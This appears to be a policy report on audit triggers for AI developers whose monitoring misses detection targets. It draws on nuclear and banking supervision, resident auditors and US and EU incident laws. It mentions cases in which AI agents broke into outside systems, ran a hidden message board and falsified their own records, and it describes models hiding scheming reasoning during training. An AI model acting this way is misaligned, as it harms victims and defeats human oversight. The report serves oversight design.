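Charnock and colleagues cite *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) for their list of events. Delaney and colleagues want developers to maintain a "safety case" for models they use internally, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The case covers whether a model could cause harm (means), whether it is inclined to (motive), and whether it would get the chance to do so undetected (opportunity). If the risk from any of the three rises,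 or a significant unforeseen incident occurs, the developer should send the regulator an updated case within 14 days. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that add up.

Monitoring is part of the opportunity argument, so a missed detection target would weaken the safety case. But under this scheme the developer responds by writing another report about itself, and no outsider has to examine the monitoring. The 14-day report would be more useful as the first document an auditor receives.

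### How nuclear regulators use triggers

The closest precedent is the Action Matrix, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used since 2000 to decide how closely to inspect each reactor. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the current rules. Plant operators submit performance indicators about 21 days after each quarter ends, and NRC inspectors add their own findings. Each indicator or finding gets a colour for its safety significance: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The combination of colours puts the plant in one of the matrix's five columns.

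| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green, apart from any white findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Other white results | An extra inspection, which reviews the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader inspection, in which the NRC also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
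| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | The most extensive inspection, a third-party assessment of the plant's safety culture, and a meeting with the NRC's commissioners |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |

A single white indicator from the second quarter of 2016 put the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey into Column 2 and led to an extra inspection, according to a listing from the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*.

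The NRC's previous system shows what can happen without fixed consequences. The agency rated each reactor about once every two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. Poor ratings could put a plant on a Watch List, but the agency then did little more than observe it. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the system's last ten years on the list. The Union of Concerned Scientists often criticises the nuclear industry, but its *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* judges the newer process better. This is an opinion about the design and doesn't establish that the matrix has prevented accidents.

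Some details of the matrix are worth copying. If a white indicator returns to green before the extra inspection is complete, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the same colour, and the plant stays in its column until the inspectors are satisfied. Under such a rule, an AI developer couldn't escape an audit by having one good quarter after a bad one. A finding also counts while the operator appeals against its colour. The NRC can depart from the matrix in rare cases, but its top staff official must approve each departure, and the agency publishes the memorandum explaining why.

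In May 2026, the NRC stopped moving plants to Column 2 for white findings that the operator identified itself. Inspectors still review the operator's analysis of these findings, but as part of routine work. The change presumably gives operators less reason to avoid looking for faults. Any audit trigger for AI developers would also have to deal with this incentive not to look.

AI monitoring meets some of the conditions that make the matrix work. Developers' logs should be detailed enough to produce quarterly figures, as OpenAI's minute-by-minute account of July showed. But the NRC uses the same indicators for every plant, decides the colour of inspection findings itself, and can close a reactor. It also has resident inspectors at the plants, so it doesn't depend entirely on the operators' figures. An AI developer under a voluntary contract would probably choose its own indicators and grade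 its own incidents, and the auditor's strongest sanction might be to complain publicly. The matrix is therefore good evidence that graded triggers are workable, but weaker evidence that companies would obey them without a regulator.

### How bank supervisors use triggers

Bank supervisors have a more statistical rule. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced it in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank with its own model of trading risk uses it to estimate, for each day, a loss that the bank should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is an "exception". Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

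The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since 2023, sorts the results into three zones. Each zone has a multiplier that supervisors use to calculate how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Normally none |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | Raises the capital requirement, by more for each further exception |
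| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Raises the requirement automatically, or forbids the bank to use the model |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. If an accurate model has a 1% chance of an exception each day, and the days are independent, the probability of at least $k$ exceptions is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{250} \binom{250}{j}\,0.01^{j}\,0.99^{250-j}.$$

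With a cut-off of five exceptions, supervisors would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of considerably worse models, which have exceptions on 3% of days. With a cut-off of seven, they would reject only 1.4% of the accurate models but accept 37.5% of the worse ones. The Committee rejected a single cut-off because none keeps both error rates low. Before supervisors act on a result in the amber zone, they should encourage the bank to present more information about its model.

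The same reasoning applies to AI monitoring. A developer's results in any one quarter depend partly on luck as well as on the quality of its monitoring, so a sensible rule would have a middle band of results that the developer must explain before anyone orders a full audit.

The numbers are harder to transfer. A bank gets a clear yes-or-no result every trading day, whereas a developer may have only a handful of serious incidents a quarter, too few for boundaries like these. Planted tests could provide enough results. Under the Committee's method, the amber zone begins at the number of failures where a system that meets its target would have at least a 95% chance of having that many failures or fewer. The red zone begins where this chance reaches 99.99%. Suppose a developer aims to catch 95% of synthetic attacks and its auditor plants 100 of them. Up to 8 misses would be green, 9 to 14 amber,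 and 15 or more red. This assumes that the tests are independent, which they wouldn't be if the auditor planted a hundred variations of the same attack.

Two smaller Basel rules would suit AI developers. If a bank can't calculate its loss or its estimate for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank doesn't benefit from missing data. The bank must also document and explain every exception, even if it remains in the green zone. A developer could document and explain every slow detection with little effort, which would give a later auditor a record to start from.

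The Basel Committee also tests individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level must calculate its capital requirement by a standard method instead of the bank's own model. Similarly, if a developer's monitoring fails only during cybersecurity tests, the audit could begin there without covering the rest of the company.

Basel's penalties work partly because they cost the bank money and partly because the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model. AI developers that miss a detection target face nothing comparable. An audit is expensive and may be embarrassing, but a company that refuses one keeps its product on the market.

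### What a usable rule has to specify

The first step is to define the metric, including its start, its end and a default for missing information. The report form from Sidhu and colleagues accepts an unknown start date, so a developer with poor logs could leave its worst cases out of the average. If the rule followed Basel, an incident with no known start would count as a miss. Sidhu and colleagues also want monitoring records to be tamper-evident, meaning that unauthorised changes leave traces. This matters more once a timestamp can trigger an audit.

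The rule should count misses over a rolling window of four quarters. If it counted them by calendar year, a miss in December and another in January would not be counted together. Each incident should also count in the quarter when the developer recognised it. Otherwise, an incident that happened in April but surfaced in July would change a figure the developer had already reported.

Severity classes should depend on facts that outsiders can check. They can usually establish whether an agent entered a computer without permission more easily than whether an incident was "serious". If the developer and the auditor disagree, the higher class could apply until they resolve the dispute, as it does during an appeal to the NRC.

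With triggers fixed in advance, the size of the miss determines the response. But a rule based only on a quarterly average can't take effect until the quarter ends. The NRC avoids a similar delay by letting an inspector's finding change a plant's column in the middle of a quarter. A detection rule could have a separate limit for single incidents, which would take effect as soon as the developer recognised that an incident had exceeded it.

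The rule also needs a deadline for notifying the auditor. It would help if the developer sent its figures every quarter, whether or not it had met the target. If it had to report only misses, the auditor couldn't tell a good quarter from a bad one that the developer hadn't reported.

A contract signed beforehand saves some time, although METR and OpenAI agreed terms only a day after METR published its proposal. The larger benefit is that the parties negotiate before either knows what the auditor will find. Charnock and colleagues want the contract to cover:

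- what the auditors can access, and how they can request more;
- how they must handle sensitive information;
- how they stay independent of the developer;
- what legal protection they have when they test systems in good faith.

The developer could also vet the auditors and prepare laptops for them in advance.

An audit of a missed detection target should cover why detection was slow, and the decisions of staff as well as the software. METR and Redwood's remit left this out. The auditor should also be able to widen the scope if the first explanation proves wrong.

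Finally, the rule has to specify when the audit ends. Charnock and colleagues describe reviews that finish once the evaluators have completed specified tests or answered each question to an agreed level of confidence, subject to a maximum length. METR and Redwood's experience supports this approach, as their planned two days at OpenAI became six. For a detection failure, an obvious end point is when the auditor has tested the repair and found that it works.

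### An illustration

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. The developer's target is a mean time to detect (MTTD) of 24 hours for incidents in which an agent gains unauthorized access.

| Step | Condition | Response | Closing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small miss | The quarterly MTTD is above 24 hours | An internal audit starts within 14 days, and the external auditor receives the results | The internal auditors have tested the repair |
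| Repeated or large miss | The developer misses the target twice in four quarters, or takes more than seven days to recognise a single incident | The developer notifies the external auditor within two days, and a targeted audit of the monitoring concerned starts within 30 days | The external auditor has tested the repair |
| Severe incident first found by outsiders | An agent breaks into another organisation's systems, and somebody outside the developer notices first | The developer notifies the external auditor within 24 hours of learning about its role, and the audit starts within 72 hours | The external auditor has explained the failure and tested the repair |

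Suppose the developer recognises three incidents in the first quarter, after 5, 20 and 65 hours. The mean is 30 hours, which narrowly misses the target. Internal auditors discover that staff don't deal with night-time alerts until morning, and the company changes its rota. In the second quarter the mean falls to 18 hours, but the auditors keep the internal audit open until staff respond promptly to a planted night-time alert.

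In the third quarter the average is 40 hours, the second miss in four quarters, so the external auditor examines how staff handle alerts and why the new rota wasn't enough. In the fourth quarter, a hosting company reports that the developer's agents have been on its servers for three days. The external auditor starts a new investigation within 72 hours, without waiting for the quarterly average.

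The rule would have applied to at least two of the 2026 cases. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July. Allowing for the day's notice, the rule would have required an external audit to start by about 24 July, whereas METR and Redwood started on 29 July. Starting five days earlier would have helped somewhat, but it would have mattered more that the contract would already have covered the reasons for slow detection, including the decision to let the run continue on 27 June.

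Anthropic found its three incidents itself, so the rule for incidents found by outsiders wouldn't have applied. But the earliest incident had gone unrecognised for at least 12 weeks, far beyond the seven-day limit. Anthropic would therefore have had to notify its auditor within two days and undergo a targeted audit within 30.

Meta's case is less clear. Irregular told Meta about the break-in, but Irregular had also run the test. Meta could argue that Irregular, as a contractor, isn't an outsider, in which case the immediate audit wouldn't be required.

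### Wording, timing and who sees the trigger

Meta's case illustrates an objection that Charnock and colleagues raise themselves, which is that triggers are hard to define precisely enough for developers to know when they must notify anyone. This gap is easy to close by defining an outsider as anyone the developer doesn't employ, but others will appear. The NRC, for example, has revised its assessment manual more than 25 times since 2000, and the changes include new criteria for entering several columns.

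The first version of a trigger will probably be flawed, so somebody must be able to amend it. If the developer can do this alone, it regains the discretion that the rule was supposed to remove. An outsider should have to approve changes like the one Anthropic made to its testing interval after missing a deadline. A developer could agree that amendments need the auditor's consent and never apply to past misses.

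It is also hard to write a rule that prevents harm. Responders took almost nine days to recognise the compromise of OpenAI's shared server. Under the illustrative rule, OpenAI would have had to notify its auditor by 7 July, the day it resumed cybersecurity tests. The agents took the first confirmed data from Hugging Face on 11 July, well before the 30-day limit for starting the audit would have expired. The auditor might have asked awkward questions in those four days, but an audit alone wouldn't have stopped the breach. To stop it, the rule would also have had to keep the affected tests paused until the auditor had checked the repair. Such a clause would be much more expensive, and developers would be less likely to accept it.

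Triggers can prompt an audit earlier if they depend on warning signs as well as harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a white indicator as a flag that goes up before a decline in performance affects risk. For AI monitoring, the equivalents would be failed planted tests, alerts left unread for too long, and near misses. Some harm will still occur before an audit is triggered, and in those cases the audit can only help prevent the next incident.

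Many triggers are visible only inside the company, which is the objection I find hardest to answer. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators would depend on accurate and timely reports from the developer. Quarterly figures and tamper-evident logs make concealment riskier, because a developer would have to falsify records to hide a miss instead of just staying silent. Auditors could also plant tests without warning the monitoring staff. But these measures don't guarantee that anyone will find a real incident that the developer has overlooked, as Anthropic did in April.

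Charnock and colleagues therefore treat event-triggered reviews as a supplement to periodic ones, for developers that can't yet host evaluators continuously. Evaluators already inside the company might notice the event themselves.

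## The case for auditors who are always present

A missed target can trigger an audit only if someone records the miss, and Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Charnock and colleagues therefore want auditors to work inside the company continuously. A serious incident would still prompt a targeted investigation, but the investigators would already have access and know the systems.

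One argument for auditors who are always present is that audits go out of date. Developers keep introducing new models internally, giving them more tools and changing the monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. However accurate it was at the time, it couldn't have covered Anthropic's earliest known incident, which happened in April, or the message board that OpenAI's agents started on 12 May.

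The problem is probably getting worse. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, and its review of the same section of the August report on 5 November. Readers therefore waited about three months for each outside review, and the company had changed a good deal in the meantime.

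Some simple arithmetic shows how much regular visits can miss. Suppose auditors visit for $v$ days once every $T$ days, and a problem that lasts $L$ days starts at a random time. The chance that a visit overlaps with the problem is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{L+v}{T}\right).$$

With a three-week visit every quarter, $v$ is 21 days and $T$ is about 91 days. At OpenAI, 48 days passed between the agents' first forbidden internet access and the moment Hugging Face cut them off, so the chance that a visit overlapped with that period would have been about 76%. The theft of data from Hugging Face lasted only about two days, so the chance of a visit overlapping with it would have been about 25%. Permanent auditors would have been there for both, although they might still have noticed nothing.

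New auditors also need time to become useful. METR and Redwood, for example, got nearly complete transcripts from OpenAI only for their third visit. Auditors who had worked at OpenAI since the spring would have known better which records existed and whom to ask for them.

Permanent auditors can also hear about problems that never enter the official record. Charnock and colleagues warn developers that employees may informally tell on-site reviewers things they haven't raised with management. They list this as a confidentiality risk, but it helps anyone trying to find missed incidents. An auditor who talked both to the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May and to the leaders handling the July outage might have connected the messages to the outage. This is easy to say with hindsight, and an auditor in a large company can't talk to everyone.

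Some evidence disappears before an auditor who is called in later can see it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to assess models during training. It is particularly concerned about scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that signs of scheming can increase during training and then vanish, because the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. The finished model may then look fine. To show how much a model can change during training, they note that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%.

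Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can. But detecting scheming takes different skills from building a product, and an outside group can use those skills at several companies. Apollo thinks this works only if outside assessments become normal practice, since one cooperative developer can't support a group of specialists.

### Resident inspectors in other industries

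Charnock and colleagues point to three American industries where government inspectors are continuously present. The table also lists the main powers federal law gives these inspectors.

| Industry | Presence | What the inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Meat production | An inspector must be present whenever a plant slaughters animals for human food | Examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards, and keep diseased meat out of the food supply |
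| Nuclear power | At least two resident inspectors at each plant | Go around the plant with the same access as regular employees, without staff warning each other that an inspector is coming |
| Banking | Examiners stay on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets | Examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath |

Nuclear power is the closest match for what AI companies now offer, because its resident inspectors have almost exactly that kind of "employee-like access." The inspectors also show how permanent auditors and fixed triggers can work together, because their findings can move a plant into a different column of the NRC's Action Matrix.

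But these inspectors have state authority. A meat plant has to stop slaughtering if no inspector is present, whereas an AI company can keep training models when its auditors are absent. Under the proposal from Charnock and colleagues, auditors would report their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that failed. The auditors could not stop a training run themselves at any stage. On 27 June, an auditor at OpenAI could have objected to letting the test continue, but somebody at OpenAI would still have had to agree to stop it.

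### What the chief executives promised

Permanent auditors went from a research proposal to company policy in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for improving AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and thought that a more capable group of agents with the same faults as those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage.

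The essay lays out a plan in three steps. Companies would first admit "embedded evaluators", then agree with other companies in democratic countries on common safety standards and limits. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, without waiting for competitors, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes their access as permanent and equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

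Reporting incidents is the evaluators' most important job for detection. If they do it properly, the public will no longer depend entirely on the company to decide whether an incident has happened.

Other chief executives responded quickly, but they didn't all promise the same thing:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Charnock and colleagues, who describe only Amodei's commitment as ongoing.
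- Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", as Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports. This was a reply to the essay as a whole and commits xAI to nothing.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedded assessments.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow. That is a good reason to be suspicious of limits that competitors would have to accept, but a weaker objection to embedded evaluators, because Anthropic took on the expense and embarrassment before anyone else had to. Still, a chief executive can easily withdraw a promise, and Karpf is right that the company being watched shouldn't have the final say.

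Anthropic has begun to keep the promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI followed in November. The terms differ between agreements, particularly on what evaluators may publish.

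### The first trials

Before these commitments, evaluators had worked inside AI companies only for short periods. METR ran a trial at Anthropic in March and later stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring with Redwood Research. The stress test was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

| Work | Published | Staff | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security | 26 March 2026 | One from METR | Three weeks |
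| Investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident | 26 August 2026 | Two from METR and one from Redwood | Six days on site |
| Test of OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour | 22 October 2026 | One from METR and one from Redwood | Three weeks |

Both monitoring tests found weaknesses that the companies hadn't known about. This is good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find problems that capable staff working on the same systems miss. Anthropic fixed one of the problems less than 24 hours after METR identified it, so an evaluator who stayed on could have tested the repair the same week.

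The trials are weaker evidence for permanent auditors in particular. The evaluators found these problems on short visits, so a supporter of periodic audits could reasonably count the trials as a success for that approach. The evaluators were also attacking the monitoring to see what it would miss, not searching old records for real incidents it had already missed. Nobody has yet published results from auditors who stayed for a year and did both.

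Incidents can happen after an auditor's visit ends, as Anthropic's experience shows. METR published its test in late March, and the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents followed in April. A permanent auditor might have noticed it before July, but only if the work covered test environments run by an outside contractor. An auditor assigned to watch the company's coding agents could have missed it despite being present throughout.

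Outsiders also struggle to tell how much activity the monitoring covers. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues point out that high coverage of one category can hide a gap elsewhere, as the monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's models weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. In September, they wrote that developers don't disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor, so there is no equivalent figure for Anthropic's trial. An auditor with permanent access could calculate this fraction for each kind of activity and update it whenever the company changed its systems.

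### Cost and scarce staff

Permanent auditors are expensive. The developer has to vet them, supply equipment and find staff to answer their questions, while the auditors give up other work. Investigations can also need a lot of computing power. METR and Redwood's AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident cost roughly $400,000 in credits.

The cost of auditors who are always present is a poor reason for a large developer to refuse them. Charnock and colleagues note that many of the arrangements resemble those for hiring an ordinary employee, and that preventing one serious incident could save enough to pay for a great deal of auditing. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The comparison assumes that auditors would prevent such incidents, which nobody has shown, but their cost is small compared with that of a two-week pause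 in training a company's newest models.

Finding the people is harder. Assuming five-day weeks, the three pieces of work in the table took 63 person-days inside the companies. If six developers each hosted two full-time auditors, the minimum at a nuclear plant, and each auditor worked 230 days a year, that would take 2,760 person-days a year, more than 40 times as much. Two people also couldn't watch everything at a company running thousands of agents.

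Money alone won't quickly produce enough qualified auditors. METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still has to find people who understand advanced models well enough to challenge the staff who build them. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to take staff away from research and pre-release testing, at least until growing demand brings more people into the field. Larger firms could supply more auditors, as Accenture is doing at Anthropic. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly.

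While auditors are scarce, some developers will have to rely on periodic and event-triggered reviews. Charnock and colleagues also discuss unannounced visits, which inspectors already use for nuclear safeguards and in food and drug factories. A company can't tidy up its records for a visit it doesn't expect. But surprise visits are difficult when auditors need security clearance and supervised access, so the developer would have to arrange most of this in advance.

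### Growing too close to the company

An auditor who spends two years in the same office will make friends there, which may make it harder to report that a colleague ignored an alert. The auditor may also come to see the company's habits as normal. If staff dismiss the same kind of alert every day for good reasons, the auditor will probably start dismissing it too.

Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the resident auditors' findings. This should help with conclusions the auditors have softened. It helps less with problems they have stopped noticing, because a reviewer who reads only their reports won't see what they left out. The reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of the original alerts and decide independently which ones deserved attention.

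Rotation deals with the second problem more directly, because a newcomer will ask why everyone ignores a particular alert. But the company loses the auditors who know its systems best, and this knowledge was one of the main reasons for having permanent auditors. Replacing half the team at a time would preserve some of it. Charnock and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods before an auditor can take a job at the developer or a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

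Auditors can also be too distant from staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that auditors can't read. An auditor whom everyone avoids learns little more than an outsider would, so auditors need to be somewhat friendly with staff. This makes the outside reviewers more important, because they can do their job without being liked.

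### What remains of the detection target

If auditors are already inside, a missed detection target doesn't need to summon them. It tells them where to look first.

The target can be stricter when auditors are always present. If every miss leads to a formal audit, the rule has to allow for some bad luck or it will waste months of work. A resident auditor can spend an afternoon on a borderline case and drop it if nothing is wrong. For example, a developer that averaged 30 hours against a target of 24 could get an outside opinion that week, instead of waiting to see whether it missed again next quarter.

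Auditors can also check the average itself. A developer that lets a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI did on 27 June, might never count the episode as an incident. A resident auditor who disagreed could reopen the case, work out when the incident began and add it to the figures, which would show that the developer had missed its target in a quarter that had seemed good.

Auditors risk spending all their time on the teams with the worst numbers. A team that never records an incident may have excellent security or useless monitoring, and the average doesn't show which. Auditors should reserve part of their time for these teams and plant tests there.

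These auditors also need some obligation to act, because an auditor who can choose what to investigate can ignore an awkward miss. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Each report could list every missed detection target and explain what the auditors did about it, or why they did nothing.

A fixed trigger remains useful as a backup in case the auditors leave. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer could decline to renew their contract after a bad quarter, just when they were most needed. The contract could therefore require a full external audit for any target missed in the year after they leave. Amodei now wants to go further than a voluntary arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, which would mean that companies no longer decide whether to host them.

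## The case for audits required by law

The outside reviews of developers' monitoring and incidents in 2026 were all voluntary, and a company can decline, narrow or end a voluntary audit. Meta has announced no outside review, and OpenAI's review did not cover how the company had handled the earlier warnings.

Voluntary audits also put the burden only on the developers who accept them. An audited company spends staff time and exposes failures that its competitors can keep quiet about. OpenAI was being criticised for a breach that was already public while Google hadn't yet disclosed its model's break-ins. If candour puts companies at this much of a disadvantage, fewer will volunteer. A law would put the same burden on every developer it covers.

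Some companies want legal duties too. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release. Such tests would do little about missed incidents, because monitoring mostly fails after the tests or during internal work they don't cover.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026), but the audits don't begin until 1 January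 2028.

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents" and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Each year an independent auditor checks compliance with Section 10, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls in detail.

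The audit therefore covers monitoring, but only in general terms. It doesn't cover Section 15, which contains the duty to report incidents. Oddly, Section 17 lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, provided that the audits under that law cover incident reporting.

Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits more modestly, as a check that companies comply with their own standards. That description is more accurate for detection, because no developer has to set a detection target.

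However, a developer that writes a target into its framework must comply with it. The auditor could then report a miss as a deviation, and the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. This would give legal force to the kind of target that Sidhu and colleagues propose in M1.3. But the compliance requirement also gives developers a good reason to leave numbers out, because a promise of only "timely" detection is hard to break.

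A yearly audit is also slow. If the auditor finishes in January and the monitoring fails in February, no outsider has to examine the failure for 11 months. The developer then has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it. An audit on this schedule can check whether repairs have lasted, but it can't be the immediate response to a missed target.

### When the reporting clock starts

A government could also learn about slow detection from incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), usually gives developers 15 days from when they discover a critical safety incident to report it.

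In Illinois, the reporting deadline is 72 hours after the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also has a 72-hour deadline whose start depends on what the developer knows. New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, according to the NYU Stern Center, but the amended law doesn't include one.

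Legislators had little choice but to count the deadline from discovery, because nobody can report an incident they don't know about. If the 72 hours had run from the first theft of Hugging Face's data on 11 July, OpenAI's deadline would have passed six days before it learned of its role. But counting from discovery lets a developer take months to notice an incident and still report it on time. Anthropic had found its three incidents by 24 July, so a report on 27 July would have met a 72-hour deadline, even though the earliest incident was at least 12 weeks old.

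The Illinois wording is probably stricter than California's in one respect, because the deadline can start running once staff have the relevant facts, even if they haven't drawn the right conclusion. Illinois's attorney general could argue that a developer in OpenAI's position had enough facts on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the agents' message board. This makes it harder for a developer to withhold evidence, but doesn't help if the developer never collects any.

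Many incidents also fall outside the definition. In Illinois, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
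- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach. Agents had falsified parts of their own records, and the test was about hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could still dispute that catastrophic risk had increased. The problem isn't limited to Illinois, whose definitions closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

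For incidents that do qualify, officials in Illinois and California could estimate how long detection took, because the developer has to give the incident's date. Neither state has to act on that estimate. Suppose a developer reports on 20 September an incident that began on 1 September. If the developer met Illinois's 72-hour deadline, it recognised the incident between 17 and 20 September, so detection took 16 to 19 days. Under California's 15-day limit, the same dates would give a range of 4 to 19 days.

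Illinois must also let the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim could alert the state before the developer noticed anything. The state has to review developers' reports but may ignore the public's. This seems backwards for catching slow detection, since a victim's report is often the first sign that a developer has been slow to detect an incident.

The California Legislature also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois has copied this requirement, with a default schedule of every three months. Developers write these summaries themselves. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. They think the state still needs to strengthen outside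 assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. California's first yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

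Each deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, assuming the European rules covered the research model.

Signatories must also give the incident's start and end dates, or their best estimates, and analyse its root cause. European officials should therefore be able to calculate detection times more accurately than American officials can. But a long detection time has no automatic consequence under the Code.

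Signatories to the Code agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The evaluators examine what the model can do, not whether the company's staff read their alerts, and a slow detection doesn't oblige the company to call them back. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

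The European Commission has more power over companies that refuse to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, if the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. A provider that denies access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation. The Commission could use Article 92 after a serious incident, but the article gives it power to evaluate models, and it would have to interpret that power broadly to examine the decision of 27 June.

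### An incident as grounds for an audit

The closest legal model for an audit after a monitoring failure is the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which covers organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and cloud computing. Under Article 32, national authorities must have the power to carry out ad hoc audits of "essential entities", which are mostly large organisations in the most critical sectors. A significant incident or a breach of the directive can justify such an audit.

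An incident can be significant even if it has not caused severe disruption or considerable damage but could, so some near misses count. An essential entity must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, so these deadlines also run from discovery.

NIS2 sets no maximum detection time, but it requires organisations to have adequate measures for handling incidents, and its definition of incident handling includes detection. An authority could therefore treat repeated slow detection as evidence of non-compliance and order an audit, even if none of the incidents did much harm.

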